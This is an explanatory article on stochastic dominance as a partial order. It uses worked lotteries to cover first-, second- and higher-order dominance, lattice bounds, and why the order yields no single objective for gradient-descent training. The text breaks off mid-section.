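# Stochastic dominance as a partial order, and why it is hard to optimise directly

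## What first- and second-order stochastic dominance mean

Stochastic dominance ranks uncertain outcomes, such as the return on a share, the yield of a crop or the payout of a lottery, without requiring the exact preferences of the person choosing. One option dominates another when every decision maker in some broad class would find it at least as good. For first-order dominance, the class is everyone who prefers more to less. For second-order dominance, it includes only those who also do not seek risk. People in a broad class often disagree, so stochastic dominance is only a partial order, a consistent ranking that may leave some pairs unranked.

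### Lotteries, distributions and utility

A random variable is a number that depends on chance. Four simple ones, all lotteries in which a bigger payment is better, will serve as examples:

- S pays 4 for sure.
- R pays 0 or 10 with equal chance.
- T pays 1 or 11 with equal chance.
- M pays 5 for sure.

Their average payments, or means, are 4, 5, 6 and 5. (A sure payment still counts as a random variable, just a dull one.)

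The distribution function F of a lottery gives, for each number x, the probability that the outcome is at most x. For R, F is 0 for negative x, jumps to ½ at x = 0, and stays there until it jumps to 1 at x = 10. For M, it jumps once, from 0 to 1, at x = 5. A lower F is better because it means a smaller chance of ending up at x or worse, so the better lottery has the lower curve on a graph.

The quantile function Q takes a probability p and returns the smallest x for which F(x) is at least p. If we line up the possible outcomes from worst to best, giving each a length proportional to its probability, Q(p) is the outcome a fraction p of the way along. For R, Q(0.3) = 0 and Q(0.7) = 10. For M, Q(p) = 5 at every p.

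A utility function u assigns each outcome a number for how much a person values it. In the theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the person picks the lottery with the highest expected utility E[u(X)], the probability-weighted average of u over the outcomes. The function u is non-decreasing if more is never worse, and concave if each further unit adds no more utility than the one before. Somebody with a concave u never prefers a gamble to receiving its mean for certain. With u(x) = √x, which is concave, the expected utility is about 2.24 for M and 1.58 for R. With u(x) = x², which is convex, it is 25 for M and 50 for R. Two people who both like money can therefore rank M and R differently. HET Website's *Riskiness* explains that economists wanted comparisons that need only the distribution functions because an outsider can't observe people's utility functions.

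### First-order dominance

X dominates Y in the first order if F_X(x) ≤ F_Y(x) for every x. The dominance is strict if Y does not also dominate X or, equivalently, if the inequality is strict for at least one x.

T dominates R by this test. F_T is below F_R from 0 up to 1 (0 compared with ½) and from 10 up to 11 (½ compared with 1), and the two curves coincide everywhere else. Any sensible definition should give this answer, because T is R with 1 added to each payment.

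Three other statements turn out to be equivalent to the condition on F:

- Q_X(p) ≥ Q_Y(p) for every p between 0 and 1.
- E[u(X)] ≥ E[u(Y)] for every non-decreasing u for which both averages exist.
- There is a coupling of the two lotteries, meaning a way to run both off one chance event while each keeps its own distribution, in which the payment from X is never below the payment from Y.

The quantile version follows almost immediately from the definitions, as Ogryczak and Ruszczyński observe in *Dual Stochastic Dominance and Related Mean–Risk Models* (2002). If F_X is nowhere above F_Y, then F_Y has reached p at every x where F_X has, so Y's p-quantile is no higher than X's. The argument also works in reverse.

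A single random draw turns the quantile functions into a coupling. If U is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 and the lotteries pay Q_X(U) and Q_Y(U), each payment has the right distribution and the first is never below the second. *A monotone isomorphism theorem* (2015) uses this "quantile coupling" as its short proof of the equivalence on the real line. For T and R, the draw amounts to a single coin toss. On heads R pays 0 and T pays 1, and on tails R pays 10 and T pays 11.

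Once such a coupling exists, expected utility takes care of itself. Wolitzky, in *Lecture 10*, of an MIT microeconomics course (2015), describes the better lottery as paying out the worse one and then sometimes adding money. Anyone who likes money likes that, whatever the shape of their u. (Wolitzky's formula for the top-up, F⁻¹(G(x)) for a draw x from the worse distribution G, can go wrong when G has jumps. The single uniform draw avoids the problem.)

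Conversely, suppose F_X is above F_Y at some point x*. Someone who cares only about getting more than x* has utility 1 above it and 0 otherwise. Their expected utility is 1 − F(x*), so they prefer Y. Everyone who prefers more to less can therefore agree on X over Y only if F_X is no higher than F_Y at every point. People with such threshold preferences are a little odd, but they still count among those who prefer more to less, and including them makes the condition so strict.

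When u is smooth, integration by parts puts the whole comparison in one line:

E[u(X)] − E[u(Y)] = ∫ u′(x) [F_Y(x) − F_X(x)] dx.

The slope u′ is never negative, so the difference can't be negative if the bracket never is. With u(x) = x, the formula for T and R gives ½ from the interval between 0 and 1 and ½ from the interval between 10 and 11. These add up to 1, which is the difference between the means of T and R.

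Stochastic dominance compares distributions, so the dominant option can still pay less on a given toss. If we change which side of the coin gives each payoff, so that T pays 1 exactly when R pays 10, then R pays more than T half the time. T still dominates R, because someone choosing before the toss faces the same odds for each as before.

The quantile trick works only when outcomes lie on a line. For more general outcomes, such as bundles of goods where one bundle may be neither better nor worse than another, the equivalence between unanimity and coupling rests on a theorem Volker Strassen published in 1965. *Almost stochastic dominance via optimal transport* (2026) restates it as a problem of moving probability, in which upward shifts carry no penalty and all other shifts carry a positive one. Y dominates X exactly when the smallest total penalty for turning the distribution of X into that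 of Y is zero.

### Second-order dominance

M, a sure 5, does not first-order dominate R, an even chance of 0 or 10. At x = 7, F_M is already 1 while F_R is still ½, and a person with u(x) = x² prefers R. But everyone who dislikes risk would choose M, which is what it means for M to second-order dominate R.

Its basic object is the integrated distribution function F2, the area under F to the left of a threshold η:

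F2(η) = ∫ F(x) dx, taken from −∞ to η, = E[max(η − X, 0)].

The right-hand side is the easier one to think with. It is the average amount by which the outcome falls short of η, counting zero whenever the outcome reaches it. X dominates Y in the second order if F2_X(η) ≤ F2_Y(η) at every threshold. The means have to be finite for this to make sense. For the four lotteries, F2 takes these values:

| Threshold η | S | R | T | M |
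|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 2.5 | 2 | 0 |
| 8 | 4 | 4 | 3.5 | 3 |
| 10 | 6 | 5 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 12 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 7 |

The values in M's column are never higher than those in R's. This also holds for values of η between the rows, because F2_R(η) is η/2 from 0 to 10 and η − 5 after that, while F2_M(η) is 0 up to 5 and η − 5 after that. So M dominates R in the second order but not the first. T also dominates R in the second order, because T's cumulative distribution curve is never higher than R's and so cannot have more area under it. M dominates S in both orders, because M gives 5 for sure and S gives 4 for sure.

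The link to utility works much as before, with a different set of awkward customers. Take someone who minds only falling short of η, and minds it in proportion: u(x) = −max(η − x, 0). This u is non-decreasing and concave, and its expected value is −F2(η). If F2_X is above F2_Y at even one threshold, the person who cares about that threshold prefers Y. In the other direction, write D(η) for F2_Y(η) − F2_X(η), suppose all outcomes lie between a and b, and integrate by parts twice:

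E[u(X)] − E[u(Y)] = u′(b) D(b) + ∫ (−u″(x)) D(x) dx, taken from a to b.

For a non-decreasing concave u, both u′ and −u″ are at least 0, so if D is never negative, everyone with such a utility function finds X at least as good as the other lottery. HET Website omits the term u′(b) D(b). This is harmless only when the two means are equal, because D(b) is the difference between them. Setting u(x) = x shows that a dominating lottery has a mean at least as high as that of the lottery it dominates.

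### Averages of the worst outcomes

One can also express second-order dominance through quantiles, though comparing them one at a time will not do. The 0.7 quantile of R is 10 and that of M is 5, even though M dominates. What works is to average the quantiles from the bottom up. The conditional value at risk at level p, or CVaR, is the mean of the worst fraction p of outcomes:

CVaR_p(X) = (1/p) ∫ Q_X(t) dt, taken from 0 to p.

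X dominates Y in the second order exactly when CVaR_p(X) ≥ CVaR_p(Y) for every p in (0, 1]. The worst half of R's outcomes averages 0, the worst four fifths average 3.75, and the whole lottery averages 5. M's average is 5 at every level.

Ogryczak and Ruszczyński, who call the same quantity tail value at risk, derive this from convex duality. Their key identity is

p · CVaR_p(X) = max over η of [pη − F2_X(η)].

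For R at p = 0.8, the maximum is at η = 10 and equals 8 − 5 = 3, which is 0.8 times 3.75. Lowering F2 at every threshold raises the bracket at every η, and therefore the maximum, so dominance in F2 implies dominance in tail averages. The converse holds because F2 is convex, so applying the same kind of transformation again recovers F2 exactly from the tail averages.

In the finance literature, readers will find the signs reversed. *A new characterization of second-order stochastic dominance* (2024), for example, works with losses, so a bigger number is worse and the tail average covers the largest values of the variable. It also calls that tail average "expected shortfall", whereas F2 is the expected shortfall below a fixed threshold. The two are easy to confuse, but the identity above relates them.

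### Mean-preserving spreads

When two lotteries have the same mean, second-order dominance compares only their risk. In *Increasing Risk*, Rothschild and Stiglitz (1970) considered four plausible definitions of Y being "more variable" than X: Y is X plus noise, every risk averter prefers X to Y, Y has more weight in its tails, or Y has a greater variance. They proved that the first three are equivalent and that the variance definition differs from them.

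They named the tail-weight idea a mean-preserving spread, which moves probability from the middle of a distribution outwards on both sides, in amounts that leave the mean unchanged. Moving half of the probability that M puts on 5 down to 0 and the other half up to 10 gives R. Equivalently, R has the same distribution as M + ε, where the noise ε is −5 or +5 with equal chance. The noise must average zero given each value of the original variable, which is a stronger requirement than being uncorrelated with it. A risk averter dislikes such noise at every starting value, and therefore on average.

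The harder direction is to start from the condition on F2 and construct the noise. A single spread gives two distribution functions that cross once, but a chain of spreads can produce several crossings, so "riskier than" would not be transitive if it were defined by a single crossing. Rothschild and Stiglitz showed that for lotteries with finitely many outcomes, the F2 condition always yields a finite chain of spreads. They then constructed the noise for each spread, combined the spreads, and reached general distributions by taking a limit. They did this only for outcomes in a bounded interval, setting aside the rest as "delicate convergence problems of little economic interest". Another theorem of Strassen's also gives the noise form, and *Not Strassen's theorem* (2026) distinguishes it from a similar theorem. Strassen's theorem starts from two distributions and gives a pair of variables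 that have them. In the similar theorem, the noisier variable is already fixed and only the less noisy one must be found, which takes at least one more step to prove.

Variance fails as a measure of risk because it penalises outcomes above the mean as much as those below it. Suppose one lottery pays 4 with probability 0.9 and 14 otherwise, while a second pays 0 with probability 0.2 and 6.25 otherwise. Both have mean 5, but the first has variance 9 and the second 6.25. A person who minds only payments below 4 is risk-averse, yet prefers the first lottery because it never pays less than 4.

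If the means differ, the dominated lottery can be reached from the dominant one by taking away money and then adding noise. In Wolitzky's general form, X dominates Y in the second order exactly when Y has the same distribution as X + Z + ε, where Z is never positive and ε has mean zero given X. For example, a sure 6 dominates R because taking away 1 gives M, and spreading M gives R.

### Higher orders

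F2 came from integrating F once, and nothing stops one from going on. Ogryczak and Ruszczyński (2001), in *On consistency of stochastic dominance and mean–semideviation models*, set F^(1) = F and let F^(k)(η) be the integral of F^(k−1) up to η. X dominates Y in order k if F^(k) for X is at most F^(k) for Y at every η. These repeated integrals are powers of the shortfall in disguise:

F^(k+1)(η) = (1/k!) E[max(η − X, 0)^k].

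Third-order dominance thus compares expected squared shortfalls, which give one large miss more weight than two misses of half the size. Integrating an inequality preserves it, so dominance at one order implies dominance at every later order for which the integrals are finite. From the second order on, the dominating lottery always has at least as high a mean. Each higher order requires agreement from a smaller class of people. The third order includes only those whose utility is non-decreasing and concave and has a non-negative third derivative.

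Repeatedly integrating Q instead of F gives what *A new class of nonparametric tests for second-order stochastic dominance* (2023) calls inverse stochastic dominance. It coincides with ordinary stochastic dominance at orders one and two, but not necessarily at higher orders.

### Where the definitions came from

Statisticians used the idea of first-order dominance before economists used it widely. Mann and Whitney (1947), in *On a Test of Whether one of Two Random Variables is Stochastically Larger…*, proposed a test based on the relative ranks of two samples. They showed that, with enough data, the test detects any case in which one distribution function lies above the other at every point. Lehmann (1955), in *Ordered Families of Distributions*, compared several precise definitions of the idea that larger values of a parameter go with larger values of the variable.

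Quirk and Saposnik (1962), in *Admissibility and Measurable Utility Functions*, connected the ordering to utility theory. Hadar and Russell (1969), in *Rules for ordering uncertain prospects*, Giora Hanoch and Haim Levy (1969), and Rothschild and Stiglitz independently introduced the second-order version to economics within about a year of each other. The 1992 survey *Stochastic Dominance and Expected Utility* reports that forms of the idea were in use as early as 1932, but dates its wide development in economics, finance, agriculture and operations research to 1969–1970.

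Rothschild and Stiglitz wrote in their acknowledgements that neither the problem nor the approach was entirely new, but that "our result is, we think, new". The HET Website, however, traces even the proof to the 1930s work of the mathematicians Hardy, Littlewood and Pólya, whose theory of majorization compares lists of numbers that have the same total by how unevenly that total is divided.

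## Why many pairs of distributions cannot be ranked

A relation has to meet three conditions to count as a partial order. Writing X ≽ Y for "X dominates Y", they are:

- Reflexivity: X ≽ X.
- Transitivity: if X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z.
- Antisymmetry: if X ≽ Y and Y ≽ X, then X and Y are the same.

First-order dominance is reflexive, transitive and antisymmetric because the ordinary ≤ between numbers is. At every x, F_X(x) ≤ F_X(x). If F_X(x) ≤ F_Y(x) and F_Y(x) ≤ F_Z(x) at every x, then F_X(x) ≤ F_Z(x) at every x. If the inequality between two distribution functions holds in both directions at every x, they are equal. *Dynamic Programming* (2024) states this as a lemma for finite sets of outcomes.

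The argument carries over to the second order with F2 in place of F. Two distributions with the same F2 also have the same F, because F is the slope of F2. F2 must be finite, because otherwise two different distributions could both have infinite F2 at every threshold, and each would dominate the other. Kertz and Rösler (2000), in *Complete Lattices of Probability Measures with Applications to Martingale Theory*, therefore admit only distributions whose lower tail has a finite average.

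Numbers also have a fourth property, completeness, which means that of any two numbers, one is at least as large as the other. Curves lack this property because one curve can be lower than another at some points and higher at others.

"The same" in the third condition means "having the same distribution". Let T pay 1 on heads and 11 on tails, and let T′ pay 11 on heads and 1 on tails. Each dominates the other, yet they pay different amounts on every toss. Dominance on random variables is therefore only a preorder, a relation that is reflexive and transitive but may lack antisymmetry. *Stochastic Dominance Under Independent Noise* (2018) accordingly reserves strict dominance for variables whose distributions differ. T and T′ can be treated as one option here because every expected-utility maximiser values them equally.

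### S against R

S pays 4 for sure, and R pays 0 or 10 with equal chance. Between 0 and 4, F_S is 0 and F_R is ½, so S has the lower curve. Between 4 and 10, F_S is 1 and F_R is still ½, so R has the lower curve. Because the curves cross, neither S nor R first-order dominates the other.

The F2 curves also cross. F2_S(η) is η − 4 for η ≥ 4, and F2_R(η) is η/2 up to η = 10. Setting η − 4 = η/2 gives η = 8, where both curves equal 4. S has the lower curve before that point and R has the lower curve after it, so second-order dominance does not rank the pair either.

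The crossing corresponds to a disagreement between people with different utility functions. A risk-neutral chooser, with u(x) = x, takes R because its mean is 5 and S pays 4. Someone with u(x) = √x takes S, whose expected utility is 2 against about 1.58 for R. Both utility functions are non-decreasing and concave, and second-order dominance requires everyone with such a function to agree, so neither R nor S dominates the other. For utilities u(x) = x^a with a between ½ and 1, S gives an expected utility of 4^a and R gives 10^a/2. These are equal when 2.5^a = 2, or a ≈ 0.76. People take S below that exponent and R above it.

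Being unranked is different from being equally good. Suppose S paid 4.50 instead of 4. The new lottery strictly dominates S, so it would rank above R if S and R were tied. But a sure 4.50 is still incomparable with R. A sure payment c dominates R in the second order only if c is at least 5, and R dominates the sure payment only if c is 0 or less, so every sure amount strictly between 0 and 5 is incomparable with R. For first-order dominance, the same is true of every sure amount strictly between 0 and 10.

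### How often two distributions are comparable

With only two possible outcomes, first-order dominance ranks every pair of distributions, because each distribution is determined by the probability of the better outcome. With three outcomes, some pairs cannot be ranked. Fried (2019), in *The probability that two random points on the n-probability simplex are comparable*, gives the example of probabilities (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) and (½, 0, ½), listed from the worst outcome to the best. The first distribution has a smaller chance of the worst outcome but also a smaller chance of the best, so neither dominates the other.

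Fried also asked how likely a random pair is to be comparable. If we independently draw two probability distributions over the same m outcomes, with all such distributions equally likely, the chance that one first-order dominates the other is 2/m. That is two thirds for three outcomes, one fifth for ten and one fiftieth for a hundred.

Fried's proof is an induction with some heavy integrals, but a shorter argument gives the same result. A random list of m probabilities is equivalent to m − 1 random cut points on the interval from 0 to 1, and the cut points in order are the values of F. X dominates Y if each of X's cut points is no higher than the corresponding one of Y's. This depends only on how the two sets interleave, and all interleavings are equally likely. For m = 3, each distribution has two cut points and there are six interleavings. XXYY and XYXY make X dominant, YYXX and YXYX make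 Y dominant, and XYYX and YXXY leave the pair unranked, so the probability that the pair can be ranked is 4/6, or 2/3. For general m, the number of interleavings in which X dominates is a Catalan number, and equally many make Y dominant, which gives a probability of 2/m.

Real options are seldom drawn like this. For example, T is R with 1 added to each payment, and such pairs are always comparable, however many outcomes they have. Fried's figure also covers only first-order dominance. Still, it shows how quickly the condition becomes harder to meet as the number of points it must hold at grows.

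### Quick checks

One can often rule out dominance without drawing any curves. If X has a lower mean or a lower worst outcome than Y, X does not dominate Y at any order.

The worst-outcome check is easy to see. Choose a threshold between the two worst outcomes. Y never falls short of it and X sometimes does, so X has the larger expected shortfall, and the larger expected power of the shortfall, which is what the higher orders compare. The mean check comes from the other end of the scale. Once η is above every possible outcome, order k + 1 compares

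E[(η − X)^k] = η^k − k η^(k−1) E[X] + terms in lower powers of η,

and for large enough η the lottery with the lower mean has the higher value. Guan, Zou and Hu (2026), in *Moment inequalities for higher-order (inverse) stochastic dominance*, who credit the result to Fishburn (1980) and O'Brien (1984), prove it by following the integrated curves out to large thresholds in this way. S fails the mean check and R fails the worst-outcome check, so no order ranks them.

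Passing both checks doesn't establish dominance. The two equal-mean lotteries that showed why variance fails as a measure of risk are an example. Lottery J pays 4 with probability 0.9 and 14 otherwise, while lottery K pays 0 with probability 0.2 and 6.25 otherwise. J has the better worst outcome, but at η = 6.25 its expected shortfall is 2.025, compared with 1.25 for K, so J does not dominate K in the second order.

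J does not dominate K at any higher order either. Guan and colleagues' inequalities extend the mean check to the averages of X², X³ and so on. At the first power where the two lotteries' averages differ, the dominating lottery must have the higher average if the power is odd and the lower average if it is even. J and K have equal means, but J has the larger variance and therefore the larger average square, so it cannot dominate K.

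In the common case where F_X starts out below F_Y and crosses it just once, X dominates Y in the second order exactly when X's mean is at least as high as Y's. *Second-order stochastic comparisons of order statistics* (2020) takes this rule from Hanoch and Levy. The difference F2_X − F2_Y falls until the crossing and then rises towards E[Y] − E[X], so it never exceeds zero if that limit is zero or below. For S and R the limit is 5 − 4 = 1, so S does not dominate R in the second order. The rule doesn't apply to J and K because their distribution functions cross twice, at 4 and at 6.25.

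In some families, every pair can be ranked. *A lattice approach to the Beta distribution induced by stochastic dominance* (2021) considers Beta distributions, a flexible family for outcomes between 0 and 1, and holds the mean fixed. The cumulative distribution functions of any two cross once, so second-order dominance ranks them all by variance, lowest first. A sure payment of the mean is at the top, and a gamble that pays either 0 or 1 is at the bottom.

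### Normal distributions

A normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ has the quantile function Q(p) = μ + σz(p), where z(p) is the quantile function of the standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1) and takes every value from −∞ to ∞. Plotted against z, the quantile functions of two normal distributions X and Y are straight lines with slopes σ_X and σ_Y. Lines with different slopes always cross, so X dominates Y in the first order only if σ_X = σ_Y and μ_X ≥ μ_Y.

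MacIver (2013), in *When does one normal distribution dominate another?*, found this surprising before doing the maths. Petrová (2018), in *Multivariate Stochastic Dominance for Multivariate Normal Distribution*, proves the counterpart for normal vectors, which requires every component of the mean to be at least as high and all the variances and covariances to be equal.

The requirement of equal spreads is severe. *Distorted stochastic dominance* (2019) gives the example of X with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and Y with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.1. Their distribution functions cross where 1 + z = 1.1z, at z = 10, an outcome of 11. Each variable has a probability of roughly 1 in 10²³ of exceeding 11. X has the lower distribution function everywhere below 11, yet neither variable first-order dominates the other, because someone might care only about outcomes above 11. *Gaussian-Dirichlet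 Posterior Dominance in Sequential Learning* (2017) calls first-order dominance "quite a blunt notion".

Second-order dominance ranks more pairs. The narrower of two normal distributions has the lower F far out in the left tail, and the two functions cross once, so the single-crossing rule applies. X dominates Y in the second order exactly when μ_X ≥ μ_Y and σ_X ≤ σ_Y. X therefore dominates Y in the example just given. A pair remains unranked when one option has both the higher mean and the larger spread, which is the ordinary trade-off between risk and return.

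### Higher orders rank more pairs but never all

At each higher order of dominance, fewer people have to agree, so moving up can only add rankings. Let L pay 2 with probability ¾ and 6 otherwise, and let N pay 4 with probability ¾ and 0 otherwise. Both have mean 3 and variance 3. Their F2 curves cross, since the shortfall at η = 2 is 0 for L and 0.5 for N, while at η = 4 it is 1.5 for L and 1 for N. L does dominate N at the third order, because N's third-order curve is never below L's. The gap between those curves is (6 − η)²/8 from 4 to 6 and zero from 6 onwards. *PySDTest* (2023), the guide to a software package for dominance tests, describes third-order dominance as reflecting a taste for positive skew. This fits the example, since L's less likely payoff is its higher one and N's is its lower one.

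No order of stochastic dominance ranks S and R. Their curves cross at 4 in the first order, at 8 in the second, at 17 in the third and at about 29 in the fourth. The crossing keeps moving right but never disappears. The class for order k contains the smooth utilities whose first k derivatives alternate in sign, starting with a non-negative one (zero counts as either sign). However large k is, this class includes a risk-neutral person, who chooses R. It also includes someone with u(x) = −e^(−x), whose derivatives alternate in sign forever. That person chooses S, because their expected utility is about −0.02 for S and −0.50 for R.

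Ignoring thresholds above the largest possible payment does not remove the requirement that the dominating option's mean be at least as high as the other's. S has the lower third-order curve throughout the range from 0 to 10, but the version of the definition for bounded outcomes, which Guan and colleagues attribute to Jean (1980), adds conditions at the upper end of the range, including this requirement on the mean.

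Unlike ordinary stochastic dominance, its quantile counterpart, inverse stochastic dominance, can rank a distribution above one with a higher mean from the third order on. Guan and colleagues show this with a gamble between 0 and 10 that ranks below a lottery paying 4 with probability 0.9 and 4.1 otherwise, even though the gamble has the higher mean. The same calculation puts S above R. At p = 1, the third inverse order compares the average of the lower of two independent draws, which is 4 for S and 2.5 for R, so a risk-neutral person's preference for R no longer prevents the ranking. The third inverse order still cannot rank R against any sure amount strictly between 0 and 2.5.

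### Greatest and non-dominated options

With a complete ranking, "the best option" is unambiguous. With a partial order the phrase could mean either of two things. A greatest option dominates every other available option. A non-dominated option is merely one that no other available option strictly dominates. For the four lotteries S, R, T and M, where T pays 1 or 11 with equal chance and M pays 5 for sure, the comparisons come out as follows:

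| Pair | First order | Second order |
|---|---|---|
| S and R | unranked | unranked |
| S and T | unranked | unranked |
| S and M | M dominates | M dominates |
| R and T | T dominates | T dominates |
| R and M | unranked | M dominates |
| T and M | unranked | unranked |

None of the four options dominates all the others in either order. M dominates S and T dominates R, which leaves T and M as the non-dominated options. T has the higher mean but M has the better worst outcome, so neither dominates the other.

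Removing T makes M the greatest option under second-order dominance. Under first-order dominance, M and R are then both non-dominated, because T was the only lottery that dominated R. Whether an option is non-dominated therefore depends on which other options are available.

A finite menu always has at least one non-dominated option. If we start with any option and repeatedly move to one that strictly dominates it, transitivity prevents us from returning to an earlier option, so the search must stop. An infinite menu may have no non-dominated option. For example, if the menu contains every sure payment below 5, each payment is dominated by a larger one that is also below 5. When there are several non-dominated options, as there usually are, a training procedure that needs a single direction of improvement must get it from something other than the order.

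### Least upper bounds

First-order dominance makes the distributions on the real line a lattice, and second-order dominance does the same for those with finite means. A lattice is a partial order in which every pair has a least upper bound and a greatest lower bound. An upper bound of two distributions is a distribution that dominates both, and a least upper bound is an upper bound that every other upper bound dominates. *A Note on Stochastic Dominance, Uniform Integrability, and Lattice Properties* (Nendel, 2020) shows how to construct these bounds for both orders. Kertz and Rösler had earlier proved completeness results, which extend the property from pairs to any collection of distributions that has an upper bound.

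Under first-order dominance, the distribution function of the least upper bound of S and R is the lower of their two distribution functions at each x. This function is 0 below 4, ½ from 4 to 10, and 1 from 10 on, so the least upper bound pays 4 or 10 with equal chance and has a mean of 7. At every probability level, its quantile is the higher of the S and R quantiles.

For the second order, the lower of the two F2 curves at each η is not a valid F2 curve, because its slope drops from 1 to ½ at η = 8, where it switches from S to R. An F2 curve must be convex, since its slope is F, which never falls. The least upper bound's F2 curve is therefore the largest convex function that is nowhere above the lower curve. This function is 0 up to η = 4, rises in a straight line to 5 at η = 10, and is η − 5 afterwards. The line's slope is 5/6, so the least upper bound pays 4 with probability 5/6 and 10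 with probability 1/6. Its mean is 5, the higher of the two means, and its worst outcome is 4, the better of the two worst outcomes.

These distributions exist, but a person may not be able to choose them. Someone offered S and R can't choose "4 or 10". Randomising between S and R doesn't help, because any mixture that gives R some chance also gives the outcome 0 some chance, and so fails the worst-outcome check against S. Splitting the stake equally between them pays 2 or 7, which fails the same check.

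The bound is still useful, because a lottery dominates both S and R exactly when it dominates their least upper bound. Anyone who requires an option to dominate several distributions can therefore replace them with one. In *Stochastic order relations and lattices of probability measures*, Müller and Scarsini (2006) note that the lattice property is important for optimisation problems with dominance requirements. They find that it holds on the real line under most known orders, but typically fails when outcomes are vectors.

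*Monotone Comparative Statics without Lattices* (Che, Kim and Kojima, 2019) gives a small example of distributions that cannot be ranked, taken from Kamae, Krengel and O'Brien (1977). Restated with fruit, one lottery gives either both an apple and a pear or nothing, with equal chance. Another gives either just an apple or just a pear, with equal chance. Both lotteries dominate an equal chance of an apple or nothing, and both dominate an equal chance of a pear or nothing. Neither of these two common lower bounds dominates the other.

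A greatest lower bound would have to dominate both of these lower bounds, so it would give an apple at least half the time and a pear at least half the time. It could never give both together, because the apple-alone-or-pear-alone lottery never does. It would therefore have to give exactly one piece of fruit every time. The both-or-nothing lottery gives nothing half the time and can't dominate such a lottery, so no greatest lower bound exists. Exchanging "both" and "nothing" throughout the argument gives a pair with no least upper bound.

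Che and colleagues instead use a weaker requirement, minimal upper bounds, of which there may be several. These exist for any two distributions over a compact set of outcomes with a best and a worst element. Müller and Scarsini keep the full lattice property for vectors by considering only distributions in which the components depend on one another in tightly specified ways.

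## Why the order gives gradient descent no objective

Gradient descent trains a model by changing its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, in many small steps. Each step moves them in the direction that lowers some chosen number fastest. (To raise a number, one lowers its negative.) Here θ denotes the parameters, and X_θ denotes the uncertain outcome of using the model with those parameters. In *Beyond Expectations* (Cen, Mei and colleagues, 2024), a paper on training models by stochastic dominance, X_θ is the return on a portfolio, the negative of the error on a randomly drawn example, or the total reward of a policy (a rule, possibly random, by which a trained system chooses its actions).

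For a given utility function u, the expected utility E[u(X_θ)] is a single number for each θ, so gradient descent can use it as an objective. Stochastic dominance does not assign such a number to each θ.

### Two ways to estimate the gradient of expected utility

Suppose that X_θ = g(ε, θ), where g is smooth in θ and ε is noise whose distribution does not depend on θ. Then, for a smooth u,

∂/∂θ E[u(X_θ)] = E[u′(X_θ) · ∂g(ε, θ)/∂θ].

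To use this formula, we draw noise, compute how fast the outcome changes with θ while the noise stays fixed, and multiply by the slope of the utility function. The average over many draws estimates the gradient. Schulman, Heess and colleagues (2015), in *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs*, call this the pathwise derivative. It swaps the derivative and the expectation, which they note requires u(g(ε, θ)) to be continuous in θ.

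The other method differentiates the probabilities instead of the outcomes. If X_θ has density p_θ, then

∂/∂θ ∫ u(x) p_θ(x) dx = ∫ u(x) ∂p_θ(x)/∂θ dx = E[u(X_θ) · ∂ log p_θ(X_θ)/∂θ].

The last step holds because the derivative of p is p times the derivative of log p. The result is the score-function estimator, known in reinforcement learning as REINFORCE. It does not use the slope of u. *Gradient Estimation and Variance Reduction in Stochastic and Deterministic Models* (2024) notes that the function being averaged need not be differentiable or even continuous.

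Let X_θ be normal with mean θ and standard deviation θ, for θ between 1 and 2. Then X_θ = θ(1 + ε), where ε is a standard normal variable. For the risk-neutral utility u(x) = x, the true gradient is 1, since the mean is θ. The pathwise estimate from a single draw is 1 + ε, which has mean 1 and variance 1. The score ∂ log p_θ/∂θ is (ε² + ε − 1)/θ, so the score-function estimate is (1 + ε)(ε² + ε − 1), which also has mean 1 but has variance 23. Subtracting a constant from u doesn't change the estimate's mean, because the score has mean zero. Subtracting θ reduces the variance to 12.

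Schulman and colleagues report that the pathwise estimator usually has lower variance when both are available, and *Extending Pathwise Gradients to Discrete Random Variables via Finite-Order Relaxation* (He and Wu, 2026) describes it as the recommended default for continuous variables. *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (Mohamed, Rosca and colleagues, 2019) surveys both methods and a third, measure-valued gradients, which can reduce variance but require more function evaluations.

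The score function is still needed when choices are discrete. For example, suppose a policy picks lottery R (0 or 10 with equal chance) with probability q and lottery S (a sure 4) otherwise. Its mean payment is 4 + q, so the gradient is 1. Every sampled payment is 0, 4 or 10, and none of these values changes when q changes slightly, so differentiating the payment gives zero. The score is 1/q when the policy picks R and −1/(1 − q) when it picks S. Multiplying the score by the payment and averaging gives 5 − 4 = 1, the correct gradient.

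### No single number can reproduce the order

Suppose a rule V gave every distribution a number, with V(X) ≥ V(Y) exactly when X dominates Y. Any two numbers can be compared, so either V(S) ≥ V(R) or V(R) ≥ V(S), and one of the two lotteries would dominate the other. But neither does, at any order, so no such V exists.

The proof doesn't assume that V is an expected utility, smooth, or easy to compute, so using a cleverer formula or a larger neural network for V can't avoid the result.

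We also cannot define V so that unranked pairs tie and V(X) > V(Y) exactly when X strictly dominates Y. S and a sure 4.50 are both unranked against R, so both would have to tie with R and therefore with each other, but a sure 4.50 strictly dominates S.

A single number can still respect the order by being higher for X than for Y whenever X strictly dominates Y, and equal whenever each dominates the other. Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, developed a theory of expected utility for people who cannot compare every pair of options. Evren (2012), in *Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations*, gives the name "Aumann utility" to a single utility function that respects an incomplete order in this way. For second-order dominance among non-negative payments, u(x) = √x is an Aumann utility. It ranks S above R, although S does not dominate R.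 The mean is an Aumann utility for first-order dominance and ranks R above S. It is not quite one for second-order dominance, because R and M (a sure 5) have the same mean although M strictly dominates R.

If an Aumann utility has a maximum, any option that attains it is non-dominated, because an option that strictly dominated it would have a higher utility. However, a higher utility does not imply dominance. If √x ranks S above R, S may dominate R, or the utility function may have ranked two options that the partial order leaves unranked.

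Aumann utilities exist for a wide class of incomplete orders. In a correction, however, Aumann (1964) reported that one theorem in the original paper was false as stated. The theorem holds if finitely many linear functions define the order, or under a stronger continuity assumption.

### A whole family of utilities can

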